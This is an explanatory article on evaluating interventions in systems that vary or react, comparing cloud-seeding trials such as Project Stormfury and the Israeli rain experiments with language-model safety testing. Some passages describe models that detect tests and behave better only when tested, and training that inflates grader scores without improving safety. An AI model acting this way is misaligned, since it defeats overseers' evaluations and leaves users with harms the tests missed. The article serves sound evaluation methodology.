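# Evaluating interventions on systems whose behaviour shifts under intervention

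## What an intervention's effect is, and how a system can react

An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, such as seeding a cloud with dry ice or retraining a language model so that it stops explaining how to make poisons. Evaluating an intervention means finding out what it changed, and comparing the system before and after is rarely enough. Most systems vary even without intervention, which evaluators call natural variability, so a wet week after cloud seeding may have been wet anyway. Some systems also react. Patients take extra medicine when a treatment disappoints them, and a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

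Cloud seeding is an old and well-documented case of the first difficulty. Language models are a newer case of the second.

### How cloud seeding is meant to work

Cloud droplets often stay liquid far below 0 °C. In *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*, Geerts and Rauber (2022) explain that a droplet warmer than about −40 °C can freeze only after touching a particle whose crystal structure resembles ice, and that such particles are far scarcer than cloud droplets. Winter clouds over mountains therefore often carry "supercooled" water that never turns into snow.

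Operators release silver iodide from aircraft, or from generators on the ground upwind of the mountain. Its crystal structure is very similar to that of ice, so droplets that meet a silver iodide particle freeze. Air that is just saturated with respect to liquid water is supersaturated with respect to ice, so vapour settles on the new crystals, which grow as the remaining droplets evaporate. Once heavy enough, the crystals fall as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way down. Dry ice also makes droplets freeze, but it does so by chilling the air around it to about −80 °C, which is cold enough for them to freeze without a particle.

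Cloud seeding can fail at an early step. Stable air in a valley can keep ground-released silver iodide from reaching the cloud, and some clouds hold too little supercooled water to be worth seeding. GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that estimates of added precipitation ranged from 0 to 20 per cent in the studies it covered.

### How developers train and test a language model

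A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, which is one source of a model's natural variability.

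Training starts with a large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text its developer would rather it didn't. Further training then changes the model's behaviour. In one common form, the developer trains the model on sample conversations that show the desired replies. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model built to imitate people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

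Many safety interventions are part of this later training. Others leave the weights unchanged and, while the model runs, add instructions or filters or correct its internal activity.

Before release, developers and outside testers give the model prompts such as harmful requests, trick questions and simulated jobs in which it operates a computer. People or other models grade the results, and the testers report rates, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Deployment is the model's ordinary use after release. Because the testers wrote or selected the prompts, real users' conversations may not resemble them.

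### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Take one experimental unit, meaning the thing that does or does not receive the treatment: a storm, a patient, a trained model. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the unit receives the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

Y(1) − Y(0).

For a treated unit, Y(0) is the counterfactual, meaning what the same unit would have done without the intervention. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new operation. The effect of the operation on Joyce is 1 − 4 = −3 years. Her doctors will never learn this, even with better instruments, because she gets only one of the two treatments. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental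 problem of causal inference.

Holland distinguished two ways round the problem, both resting on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to argue that something observable equals the missing outcome. A person who flicks a light switch trusts that the room would have stayed dark otherwise. Two units may be so alike that one can stand in for the other, or one unit may be so stable that its earlier behaviour can stand in for its later behaviour, provided that the first measurement does not change it. Early cloud-seeding flights with dry ice came close to this ideal. The clouds were flat sheets, uniform over large areas and stable for longer than the experiment lasted, and the ice appeared where and when theory predicted. According to the US National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* (2003), such a result needed no elaborate statistics. Most clouds that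 people want to seed lack this uniformity and stability.

With a language model, a developer can keep the old weights, put the same question to the old and new versions, and see both answers. The question does not change the weights, so the first run cannot affect the second, and repeating the question many times averages out the randomness in word choice. This comparison measures the effect only on answers to the test questions, and only for one trained model. For the effect of the training method in general, the unit is the training run, and a second run from a different random start may give a different result. Measuring the effect in ordinary use requires answers that the test did not collect.

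Holland's second approach is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. This average is the mean of Y(1) over all units minus the mean of Y(0). Some units provide information about the first mean and others about the second. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how the units came to be in each group.

### Random assignment and the terms that go with it

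Four invented storms are enough to show the machinery.

| Storm | Rain if unseeded, Y(0) | Rain if seeded, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 mm | 3 mm | +1 mm |
| B | 4 mm | 5 mm | +1 mm |
| C | 6 mm | 7 mm | +1 mm |
| D | 8 mm | 9 mm | +1 mm |

No evaluator ever has this table. For each storm the rain gauges record one of the two amounts.

Random assignment means that chance decides which units get the treatment. Here, someone draws two of the four storms from a hat and seeds those. There are six possible draws, and the mean rainfall of the seeded storms minus that of the unseeded ones is −3, −1, 1, 1, 3 or 5 mm, depending on the draw. The average of these differences is exactly 1 mm, the true effect. A single trial can still be inaccurate, and in one draw in three seeding appears to reduce the rain. But the errors average to zero across the possible draws, and they shrink as the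 number of storms grows.

A covariate is a quantity that the treatment cannot affect and that helps to predict the untreated outcome, such as the rain in a gauge upwind of the seeding aircraft. Suppose this gauge always caught 1 mm less than the target area would get unseeded. Subtracting its reading from the target area's rainfall would then leave 1 mm for every unseeded storm and 2 mm for every seeded one, so any of the six draws would give the right answer. Real covariates predict much less well. Geerts and Rauber point out that the resemblance between rainfall at two places fades quickly with distance, so a gauge far enough away to be unaffected by the seeding is also a weaker predictor. To ensure that the treatment cannot affect a covariate, Holland requires its value to be settled before the treatment begins.

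A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment did nothing and every other assumption of the calculation held. Suppose storms C and D were drawn for seeding, the gauges recorded 2, 4, 7 and 9 mm, and the difference in means was 5 mm. If seeding did nothing, the four readings would have been the same whichever storms the evaluator drew, and only one of the six possible draws would have put the two largest in the seeded group. Counting only results in favour of seeding, p = 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the smallest p-value possible with four storms. With eight storms, four of them seeded, there are 70 possible draws and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014.

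People misread p-values constantly, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misreadings of p-values and their relatives. The commonest is to take the p-value for the probability that the treatment does nothing. Another of their warnings bears directly on reactive systems: the p-value tests all the assumptions together, so a tiny one may mean that the treatment works, or that somebody broke the protocol, or that somebody measured several outcomes and published the best. (With ten independent outcomes and a useless treatment, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 40 per cent.)

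A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the effect sizes that there is no strong evidence against, meaning that a test of any of them would give a p-value above 0.05. Over many valid studies, 95 per cent of the intervals built this way contain the true effect. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of 3. The first has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2, which gives an interval from about −0.9 to 6.9 and a p-value of 0.13. The second has a standard error of 1, which gives an interval from about 1.0 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.003. Someone who recorded the first trial as "did not work" and the second as "worked" would be reporting a conflict between two trials that found the same difference.

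Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if it exists, where "detects" usually means a p-value of 0.05 or less. The designers of a randomised seeding project in Wyoming planned for 100 to 150 cases, assuming that seeding added 15 to 20 per cent to a storm's precipitation. They collected 118 over six years. Geerts and Rauber report that the effect was much smaller and that establishing it would have taken over 1,000 cases. Even when power is fairly high, two trials of a real effect can disagree by chance. If each has 80 per cent power, the chance that both detect the effect is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is 32 per cent.

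### Five reactions, and when they count as part of the effect

These statistical methods deal with chance, but the evaluator still has to decide what Y(1) and Y(0) should include. When a system reacts to the intervention, this choice can matter more than the sample size.

Medicine has addressed this issue most explicitly. Under 2021 guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, researchers should define an "estimand" before a clinical trial, which is a precise statement of the effect they want to measure. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain scores by 3 points, but patients on placebo, still in pain, take an extra tablet that lowers theirs by 2. The difference between the groups is then 1 point, though it would have been 3 if no extra tablets had been available. Both figures are valid. The guidance calls the first approach a treatment-policy strategy, which suits questions about prescribing the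 drug where other painkillers are available. It calls the second a hypothetical strategy, which suits questions about what the drug does without them.

The extra tablet shows a system adapting to its treatment, and clouds can adapt too. Trials in South Africa, Mexico and Thailand seeded clouds with salt-like particles, which help droplets merge instead of freezing them. Statistical analysis pointed to more rain, but later than the original hypothesis allowed. According to the National Academies, the researchers attributed the delay to changes in the clouds' air motions. A water manager should count that rain as an effect of seeding, since it would not have fallen otherwise, but a physicist testing whether the particles make droplets merge should not. Model developers face the same choice when training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, or leads users to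 reword what they ask. If they are deciding whether to release the model, they should count both consequences as part of the effect.

Unlike clouds, people sometimes behave differently because they are being tested, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect. Some language models do too. This biases an estimate of a treatment's effect if the treatment changes how the system reacts to being tested. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10 per cent of the relevant conversations, both in tests and in ordinary use. After safety training, the rate falls to 2 per cent in tests but stays at 10 per cent in ordinary use, because the training tied the good behaviour to cues that only tests contain. The tests show an improvement of 8 percentage points, but users get none. If the model had instead behaved 5 points better in tests than in ordinary use, both before and after training, the tests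 would have understated the rate of harmful help but measured the change correctly, because the 5 points cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

Even this reaction counts as part of the effect for a company that will run its model only under conspicuous monitoring, because the company wants to know how the model behaves under that monitoring. Everyone else wants to know how the model would behave if it did not think it was being tested. This hypothetical is ambiguous, as is the FDA guidance's "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that none is available or that the patient does not need it. For a model, it could mean that the test contains no cues that reveal it is a test, or that the model has lost the ability to spot such cues. A model that has lost this ability is a different model, and may differ in other ways as well.

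Writing Y(1) for a single storm assumes that seeding other storms doesn't affect its rain. Spillover, an effect of treating one unit on the outcome of another, violates this assumption. The National Academies note that researchers have released tracer material beneath one growing cloud and found it in the rain of its neighbours. If seeding adds 1 mm to both the target and the comparison cloud, the measured difference is zero although both gained. If the target gains 1 mm and its neighbour loses 1 mm, the measured difference is 2 mm although the region as a whole has gained nothing. Both figures are biased estimates of the effect on the target cloud. For a regional water authority, the neighbour's gain or loss is part of the effect, so it has to be measured and included in the total. Geerts and Rauber report that the public objection they hear most often is about rain "stolen" from areas downstream,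 and that the uncertainty there is at least as large as in the target area.

Good operators create the next problem by doing their job well. Over Toyama Bay in Japan in January 2026, a ground team passed information on which clouds were fit for seeding to an aircraft crew, who adjusted their route and dropped dry ice near the selected clouds, as *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026) describes. That is sensible practice. It also means that the seeded clouds differed from the others before any dry ice reached them. Holland gives the size of the resulting error when the treatment adds the same amount everywhere:

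measured difference = true effect + (mean Y(0) of treated units − mean Y(0) of untreated units).

If an operator always seeds storms C and D because they look promising, the measured difference is 1 + (7 − 3) = 5 mm, and adding a thousand more storms chosen the same way will not reduce it. Selection can also make an intervention look less effective than it is. A developer who applies extra safety training only to the worst-behaved versions of a model may find that they still look worse than the rest, even if the training helped.

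Choosing units by their state determines which units the estimated effect applies to, but it is never part of what the treatment does to a unit. To measure what seeding adds to the clouds a good forecaster would pick, one can let the forecaster pick first and then randomise which of the picks are seeded. What a whole programme adds to a season also depends on how much of the season's precipitation comes from the chosen storms. If they bring 30 per cent of it and seeding adds 10 per cent to them, the season gains 3 per cent. Geerts and Rauber complain that operators commonly quote increases of 5 to 15 per cent without indicating whether they mean the increase for the chosen storms or for the whole season.

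The last reaction arises when training optimises the measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A statistic that tracked something useful tends to stop tracking it once people make it a target. Reinforcement learning raises whatever score the grader gives. If graders prefer long, confident, agreeable answers, training makes answers longer, more confident and more agreeable, whether or not they become more accurate or safer. A later test that relies on the same kind of grader will then show a large and perfectly repeatable effect. This result correctly estimates the effect on the score, which is all that matters for some purposes, such as when the aim is output in a fixed file format and the grader checks the format. But it overestimates the effect on safety by an unknown amount.

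Something similar can happen in systems that don't optimise anything. Meteorologists infer rainfall from the strength of a radar echo, and the conversion depends on the sizes of the drops. The National Academies warn that cloud seeding may change those sizes. If it does, a stronger echo from a seeded cloud need not mean more water on the ground.

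## Measuring how much the system varies when left alone

Between 1962 and 1983 the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. Its best results came from Hurricane Debbie in August 1969, when the strongest winds fell by almost a third on one day of seeding and by about a seventh on another. The project's scientists had only a rough idea of how often unseeded hurricanes weakened like that, and later flights showed that they often did so.

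### The seeding of Hurricane Debbie

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in and around the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud that surrounds its calm centre. Sheets (1973), in *Analysis of STORMFURY Data Using the Variational Optimization Approach*, describes how the project's reasoning changed. The original idea was to freeze supercooled water in the eyewall itself, so that the heat released would lower the pressure there and reduce the pressure difference that drives the wind. Stanley Rosenthal, who built the project's computer model of a hurricane, objected that the eyewall drives the storm's circulation, so heating it might make the storm stronger.

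The revised plan was to stimulate clouds farther out. These would take in some of the moist air flowing towards the eyewall near the sea surface, and the eyewall would re-form at a larger radius. Inflowing air spins faster as it nears the centre, so air that rose farther out would not reach the previous top speed. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), even a 10 per cent reduction in the strongest winds would have been worthwhile, because a hurricane's destructive potential rises steeply with their speed.

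*Project Stormfury* (1970), the annual report by the U.S. Navy and ESSA, NOAA's predecessor, describes the operation. On both 18 and 20 August, five jets flew into Hurricane Debbie about two hours apart, and each dropped up to 208 canisters of silver iodide from the eyewall outwards. Two other aircraft with matched instruments took turns crossing the storm at about 3,600 metres, from before the first seeding until five or six hours after the last.

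On 18 August the maximum wind fell from 182 to 126 km/h, or 31 per cent. The storm then recovered, and on 20 August the wind fell from 183 to 156 km/h, or 15 per cent. *The Hurricane Modification Project* (Gentry, 1970), written by the project's director, gives 99 and 84 knots for 20 August, also a fall of 15 per cent, though some later accounts give 18 per cent.

He wrote that nobody knew whether seeding had caused the decrease. The project's advisory panel, whose five members included the chaos theorist Edward Lorenz, said that more analysis of the Debbie data probably could not prove that seeding had worked, since similar decreases were easy to find in the records of unseeded hurricanes. The panel still found the results encouraging enough to justify more experiments, though not a seeding service.

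### What the project knew about unseeded storms

Gentry did have some figures on natural variability. The pressure at the storm's centre rose as the winds fell on 18 August, and pressure had risen that fast in only 9 per cent of 502 periods of similar length in other tropical cyclones. He could say only that winds fell as much as they did on 20 August on considerably fewer than half of hurricane days.

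Sheets turned such records into odds in an appendix to the U.S. Navy and ESSA report. Using Atlantic hurricanes from 1961 to 1968, he assumed that 12-hour changes in an unseeded storm's maximum wind average zero, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a departure from the average) of 12 per cent. The rival hypothesis was that seeding shifts the average to −10 per cent without changing the standard deviation. A fall of 30 per cent is 5.7 times as probable under the seeding hypothesis, and a fall of 15 per cent is twice as probable, so the results from the two days together are about 11 times as probable. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in the seeding hypothesis would end up 92 per cent confident, and someone who started at 10 per cent would end up at 56 per cent.

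The arithmetic is correct, but the odds depend heavily on the assumed behaviour of unseeded storms. If unseeded storms like Debbie lose 10 per cent on average, the two hypotheses predict the same result, so the data don't favour either one.

Sheets's records were a doubtful guide to storms like Debbie. He calculated winds from central pressures taken every six hours, whereas aircraft measured Debbie's winds directly. He also included hurricanes at any stage of development, while the project wanted strong storms with well-formed eyewalls. In 1969 the project chose not to seed Hurricane Inga, which was technically eligible, partly because it was weak and had a poor eyewall. The advisory panel called existing knowledge of natural variability inadequate and asked for flights into unseeded hurricanes, made in the same way as the flights after seeding.

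### What the unseeded storms did

Those flights took place in the late 1970s, using two new aircraft that NOAA had bought to repeat the Stormfury experiments. Willoughby reports in *The P-3 Era of Airborne Hurricane Research* that unseeded hurricanes frequently replaced their eyewalls, and that the change looked exactly like the expected result of seeding. A ring of thunderstorms forms outside the eyewall and cuts off its supply of moist air. The original eyewall then dies away and the winds drop, though the storm may strengthen again later.

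NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* gives frequent eyewall replacement in the most intense hurricanes as one of two main reasons why a 1985 review doubted the project's successes. The project had selected strong storms with distinct eyewalls, which were likely to weaken without intervention.

The other reason was that hurricane clouds hold plenty of ice and very little supercooled water, which left the silver iodide with little to freeze. Weickmann (1978), in *Project STORMFURY*, had already complained that nobody had measured cloud particles or air motions above the freezing level in any of the storms seeded between 1961 and 1969. He cited an estimate that seeding could, at best, add as much energy as the clouds release naturally in 31 seconds. Debbie's weakening has a common natural explanation and the silver iodide had little water to freeze, so most of the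 reason for thinking that seeding affected the storm is gone, although an effect can't be ruled out.

### Why two successes were weak evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that untreated storms of the chosen kind weaken as much as Debbie did on 40 per cent of days. Seeding that had no effect would then appear to work on both of two independent days with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. The full record is no more convincing. NOAA counts eight days of seeding in four hurricanes, and the storms weakened by 10 to 30 per cent on four of those days. At a natural rate of 40 per cent, four or more of the eight days would show such weakening about 41 per cent of the time even if seeding did nothing.

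The project attributed the lack of response on the other four days to badly executed seeding or poorly chosen storms. This was partly reasonable, since on two of those days the silver iodide apparently went into almost cloudless air and the storm hardly received the treatment. But an evaluator who looks for mistakes only on days without a response, and excludes the days where they find one, will raise the measured success rate of any treatment, including a useless one. Someone who does not know what the winds did should decide which days to exclude.

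Debbie's two days were not independent either. Sheets treated them as independent because 38 hours separated the seeding operations, and he estimated that the storm would have replaced the air near its centre within about 18 hours. That is a reason to discount leftover silver iodide, but two days of the same storm have other things in common. According to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*, Debbie formed a second, outer eyewall on 19 August, before the second round of seeding, and by the last seeding on 20 August the inner eyewall had almost disappeared. The second fall in wind may therefore have been a late stage of a change already under way. If weakening on one day raises the chance of weakening two days later from 40 to 70 per cent, the chance of two false successes rises from 16 to 28 per cent.

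### Observing untreated units first

The remedy is to measure untreated units as if they were being treated, before treating any. For hurricanes, this means writing down the rule for choosing a storm, waiting until one qualifies, and flying the full set of missions without releasing any silver iodide. The crews should set an imaginary seeding time and compare the winds before and after it, using the same instruments, altitude and interval as in the real experiment. Using a different selection rule would measure the natural variability of a different population, as happened with the 1961–68 records.

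Averaging repeated measurements reduces some of the variation. Sheets notes that the wind at a fixed position relative to a storm's centre can change by 30 per cent or more within a few minutes, which is as large as the biggest effect claimed for seeding. In four or five storms, averaging the strongest winds over short times and distances cut the fluctuation to less than a third. But averaging over a few minutes cannot remove the effect of an eyewall replacement, which lasts for hours, and researchers can learn how often these replacements happen only by observing more storms.

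Estimating the natural rate of change takes a fair number of untreated units. If 8 of 20 untreated storms weaken, the estimated rate is 40 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. The chance that two independent storms would both weaken naturally and be mistaken for successes could then be anywhere from 5 to 38 per cent. Even a good baseline can go out of date, so it is safer to keep observing untreated units while the trial runs.

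### Starting treatment at a peak

Eyewall replacement is specific to hurricanes, but a system may also improve after treatment for a more general reason, called regression to the mean. If an evaluator treats a fluctuating system when its readings are unusually high, the next readings will tend to be lower even if the treatment has no effect. A very high reading usually combines a high underlying level with an upward fluctuation, and the fluctuation is unlikely to repeat in full.

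When the average and spread stay constant and the relation between readings is linear, the expected size of the change is simple to calculate. Let μ be the long-run average, x the reading at the start of treatment, and r the correlation between readings separated by the length of the trial. Without treatment,

expected later reading = μ + r(x − μ).

Suppose that wind speeds in a type of storm average 160 km/h, that the correlation r between speeds 12 hours apart is 0.5, and that a crew begins seeding when the wind reaches 182 km/h. The expected wind speed 12 hours later is 160 + 0.5 × 22 = 171 km/h, a fall of 6 per cent even if seeding has no effect. It is unclear how much this contributed to Debbie's weakening. The project wanted strong storms, but the choice of 18 August also depended on the range of the aircraft and the forecast track.

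In tests of language models the error can be much larger. A model might give a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. A developer who collects one answer to each prompt will find about 100 failures. If the developer then retrains the model and tests it again on those 100 prompts, only about 10 will fail even if the retraining did nothing, an apparent improvement of 90 per cent. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the drop smaller but does not eliminate it. The simplest check is to run the old model again on the same 100 prompts. Its failures will also drop, and only the difference between the two models' new results can count as an effect of the retraining.

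### Where a language model's variation comes from

For a language model, the equivalent of an unseeded flight is testing the same model twice, or training it twice by the same method, and measuring how much the results differ. Four sources of variation matter most, and collecting more answers reduces the variation from only one of them.

Language models generate words partly at random, so any rate measured from their answers is uncertain. If 10 of 1,000 independent answers are harmful, the measured rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Some variation can remain even when a model is set to always pick the most probable word. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The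 answers differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, and batch size affected how the computer rounded its calculations.

**Prompt wording.** *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, moved the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is small and old, and the figure is a maximum, so current models may well vary less. But an evaluator can't tell without trying several wordings of each request, which shows how much of a result depends on the request and how much on its phrasing.

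**Training seed.** A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training it can determine the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Copies that score alike on familiar material can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar material, which is often what safety tests examine.

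Sampling more answers from the same copy of a model does not reduce the variation between seeds. Suppose that the rate of harmful answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If a developer trains one model with a new method and one with the old, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 points from seed variation alone. An apparent improvement of 0.5 points would then be weak evidence that the new method is better, even with a million answers from each model.

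**Grader error.** Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better in over 80 per cent of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. Finding rare harmful answers is a different task, in which even a low rate of false alarms can distort the results. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are harmful, and a grader catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. It then flags 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89 per cent of all answers, and more than half of those are harmless. An intervention that halves the true rate lowers the flagged rate only to about 1.45 per cent, a reduction of less than a quarter. Evaluators can estimate these errors and correct for them by having people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers.

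### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether an intervention reduces a model's rate of misbehaviour from p₁ to p₂, and collects n independent responses from each version. The variance of the measured difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports an effect when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference scatters around the true one, and 80 per cent of the time it lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80 per cent power, the true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

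n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. To detect a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the developer needs 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025, or about 4,700 responses from each version. At that size the old model would misbehave about 47 times and the new one about 23 times. With the imperfect grader described above, the rates to tell apart are 1.89 and 1.45 per cent, and the requirement rises to about 13,000.

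Responses to the same prompt are rarely independent. If a prompt tricks the model once, it will probably do so again. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 4,700 responses become about 26,000. A correlation of 0.5 is high. It means that if one response to a prompt is harmful, the next has about a 50 per cent chance of being harmful too, compared with 1 per cent for a response picked at random.

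| Fall in misbehaviour rate | Responses per version, all independent | Responses per version, ten per prompt, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 2,400 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 26,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 260,000 |

The design with 26,000 responses uses about 2,600 prompts, while collecting one response per prompt takes 4,700 prompts but far less computing. Which is cheaper depends on whether prompts or responses cost more. Even with unlimited repeats, the test needs at least about 2,300 prompts, because repeats only add information about the prompts already in it. Ignoring the correlation between responses to the same prompt makes results look more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that on some popular tests with groups of related questions, the correct standard error was over three times the one calculated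 as if the questions were independent.

These figures assume the two versions answer different prompts. If both answer the same ones, much of the variation between prompts cancels out, and the required sample can be far smaller. The reduction depends on how often the two versions fail on the same prompts, which a small pilot run can show.

When the outcome is an average instead of a rate, each group needs 7.85 × 2σ²/d² units, where σ is the standard deviation between units and d is the effect to detect. With Sheets's figure of 12 per cent for the natural standard deviation, a trial of hurricane seeding would have needed about 23 seeded and 23 unseeded storms to detect a 10 per cent reduction in wind. Stormfury and the experiment that preceded it seeded four storms in ten years. Unseeded storms were much easier to find, and using a very large number of them for comparison would have reduced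 the number of seeded storms needed to about 12.

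## Randomising the treatment: the Israeli rain trials

Project Stormfury seeded too few hurricanes for a randomised comparison, but rain days are far more common. Most of Israel's rain comes in winter storms from the Mediterranean. Between 1961 and 2020, researchers in Israel ran four randomised trials of cloud seeding with silver iodide. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) reports the fourth trial and summarises the other three.

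| Trial | Years | Size | Area | Estimated change in rain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel 1 | 1961–67 | 364 days | North and centre | +15% | 0.009 |
| Israel 2 | 1969–75 | 388 days | North (the published analysis) | +13% | 0.028 |
| Israel 3 | 1975–95 | About 20 winters | South | No benefit | – |
| Israel 4 | 2013–20 | 206 units, covering 231 days | Basin of Lake Kinneret, in the north | +1.8% (95% interval −11% to +16%) | 0.40 |

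The results of Israel 1 and 2 led the authorities to seed clouds over northern Israel every winter from 1975 to 2013. Analyses of those unrandomised years raised doubts about the effect of seeding, and the Israel Water Authority could now spend its money on desalination instead. It commissioned Israel 4 to find out whether seeding was still worthwhile, and stopped seeding after getting the result.

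### Choosing the days before the draw

Israel 4 tested seeding as the national water company would normally carry it out, using aircraft on set routes and 16 ground generators. A day could enter the trial only if the forecast showed at least 2 mm of rain on the target area, winds that would carry the silver iodide there, and some cloud tops colder than −8 °C. Staff then watched the weather as it arrived, and needed suitable clouds on the satellite images, echoes on the radar, enough wind, a working aircraft and open airspace.

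These rules also determined which question the trial could answer. The planners excluded days with little forecast rain because the extra water would not have paid for the flight. If they had wanted to find the largest effect that seeding can have, they might instead have excluded very wet days, since several physical studies suggest that seeding works best on clouds that naturally produce rain inefficiently. The included days accounted for 79.5 per cent of the target area's rain during the trial.

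The planners next chose the experimental unit. Observers measured the rain once a day, at 06:00 Universal Time, so the natural unit was the 24 hours between readings. But suitable clouds sometimes appeared late in this period. An aircraft needed about two hours to reach its route, and the silver iodide from the western routes took another half an hour to reach the target. If the staff approved a day at 01:00, most of the rain they could influence would fall after the next reading. The planners therefore combined two days into one 48-hour unit whenever the decision came between 20:00 and 03:00. They chose 20:00 because it gave slightly less noisy estimates than the other cut-off times they tested on past rainfall.

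Only after declaring a unit eligible did the staff open a sealed envelope, which told them whether to seed. This is concealed assignment, and it matters because eligibility involves judgement. Imagine that half the candidate days are promising and average 15 mm of rain, while the other half are marginal and average 5 mm. Staff who know that the next envelope contains an instruction to seed might reject one marginal day in five to avoid a wasted flight. The seeded days would then average

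(0.5 × 15 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = 10.6 mm,

against 10 mm for the unseeded days. Useless seeding would appear to add nearly 6 per cent, which is as large as some of the effects that researchers hope to find.

Sealing the envelopes isn't quite enough if people can guess what is in them. To keep the two groups equal in size, the statisticians put seven instructions to seed in each set of 14 envelopes for 24-hour units, and six in each set of 12 for 48-hour units. Anyone who knew this and kept count could predict the last envelope in each set with certainty, and sometimes several more. On average, 1.75 envelopes in a set of 14 are predictable. The statisticians did not tell the staff about the balancing.

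The trial still had mistakes. Some envelopes were duplicates, so the staff used four assignments twice. They also assigned one 48-hour unit with an envelope meant for a 24-hour unit. On one day assigned to seeding, the generators ran but the aircraft stayed on the ground because there was almost no rain. The analysts counted that day as seeded, following the rule called intention to treat. Dropping the day would have made seeding look better than it was, because similar dry days stayed in the unseeded group.

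K. Ruben Gabriel, the statistician who had analysed Israel 1, recommended in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that statisticians work closely with meteorologists while designing a trial and while exploring its data afterwards. He thought statisticians should keep some distance when supervising the trial and carrying out the main test.

### One outcome, one test and one early look

Israel 4's planners named one primary outcome, average rainfall at the gauges in the main target area, and one test of whether seeding increased it. Results for smaller areas were secondary. The Israel Meteorological Service measured the rain, so the team doing the seeding did not produce the outcome data.

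The test was a larger version of drawing four storms from a hat. A computer made 10,000 new random assignments, following the same balancing rules and repeating the mistakes with the envelopes. For each one, it calculated the apparent effect of seeding from the rain that actually fell. The p-value is the fraction of these assignments that gave a larger apparent effect than the real assignment did. The method needs no assumption about how rainfall varies from day to day, which is useful because a few very wet days can dominate a winter's total.

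Naming the test in advance prevents the analysts from trying several and reporting the best. To run more than one, they can divide the 5 per cent threshold among the tests, which is called the Bonferroni method. *A Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement* uses this method to judge four trials of salt-like particles. With two tests, each has to reach p = 0.025, and with five, each has to reach 0.01. The stricter thresholds reduce the power of each test. The planners of Israel 4 calculated that including more hypotheses would greatly reduce their chance of proving the main one, so they left questions such as which clouds responded best for later papers.

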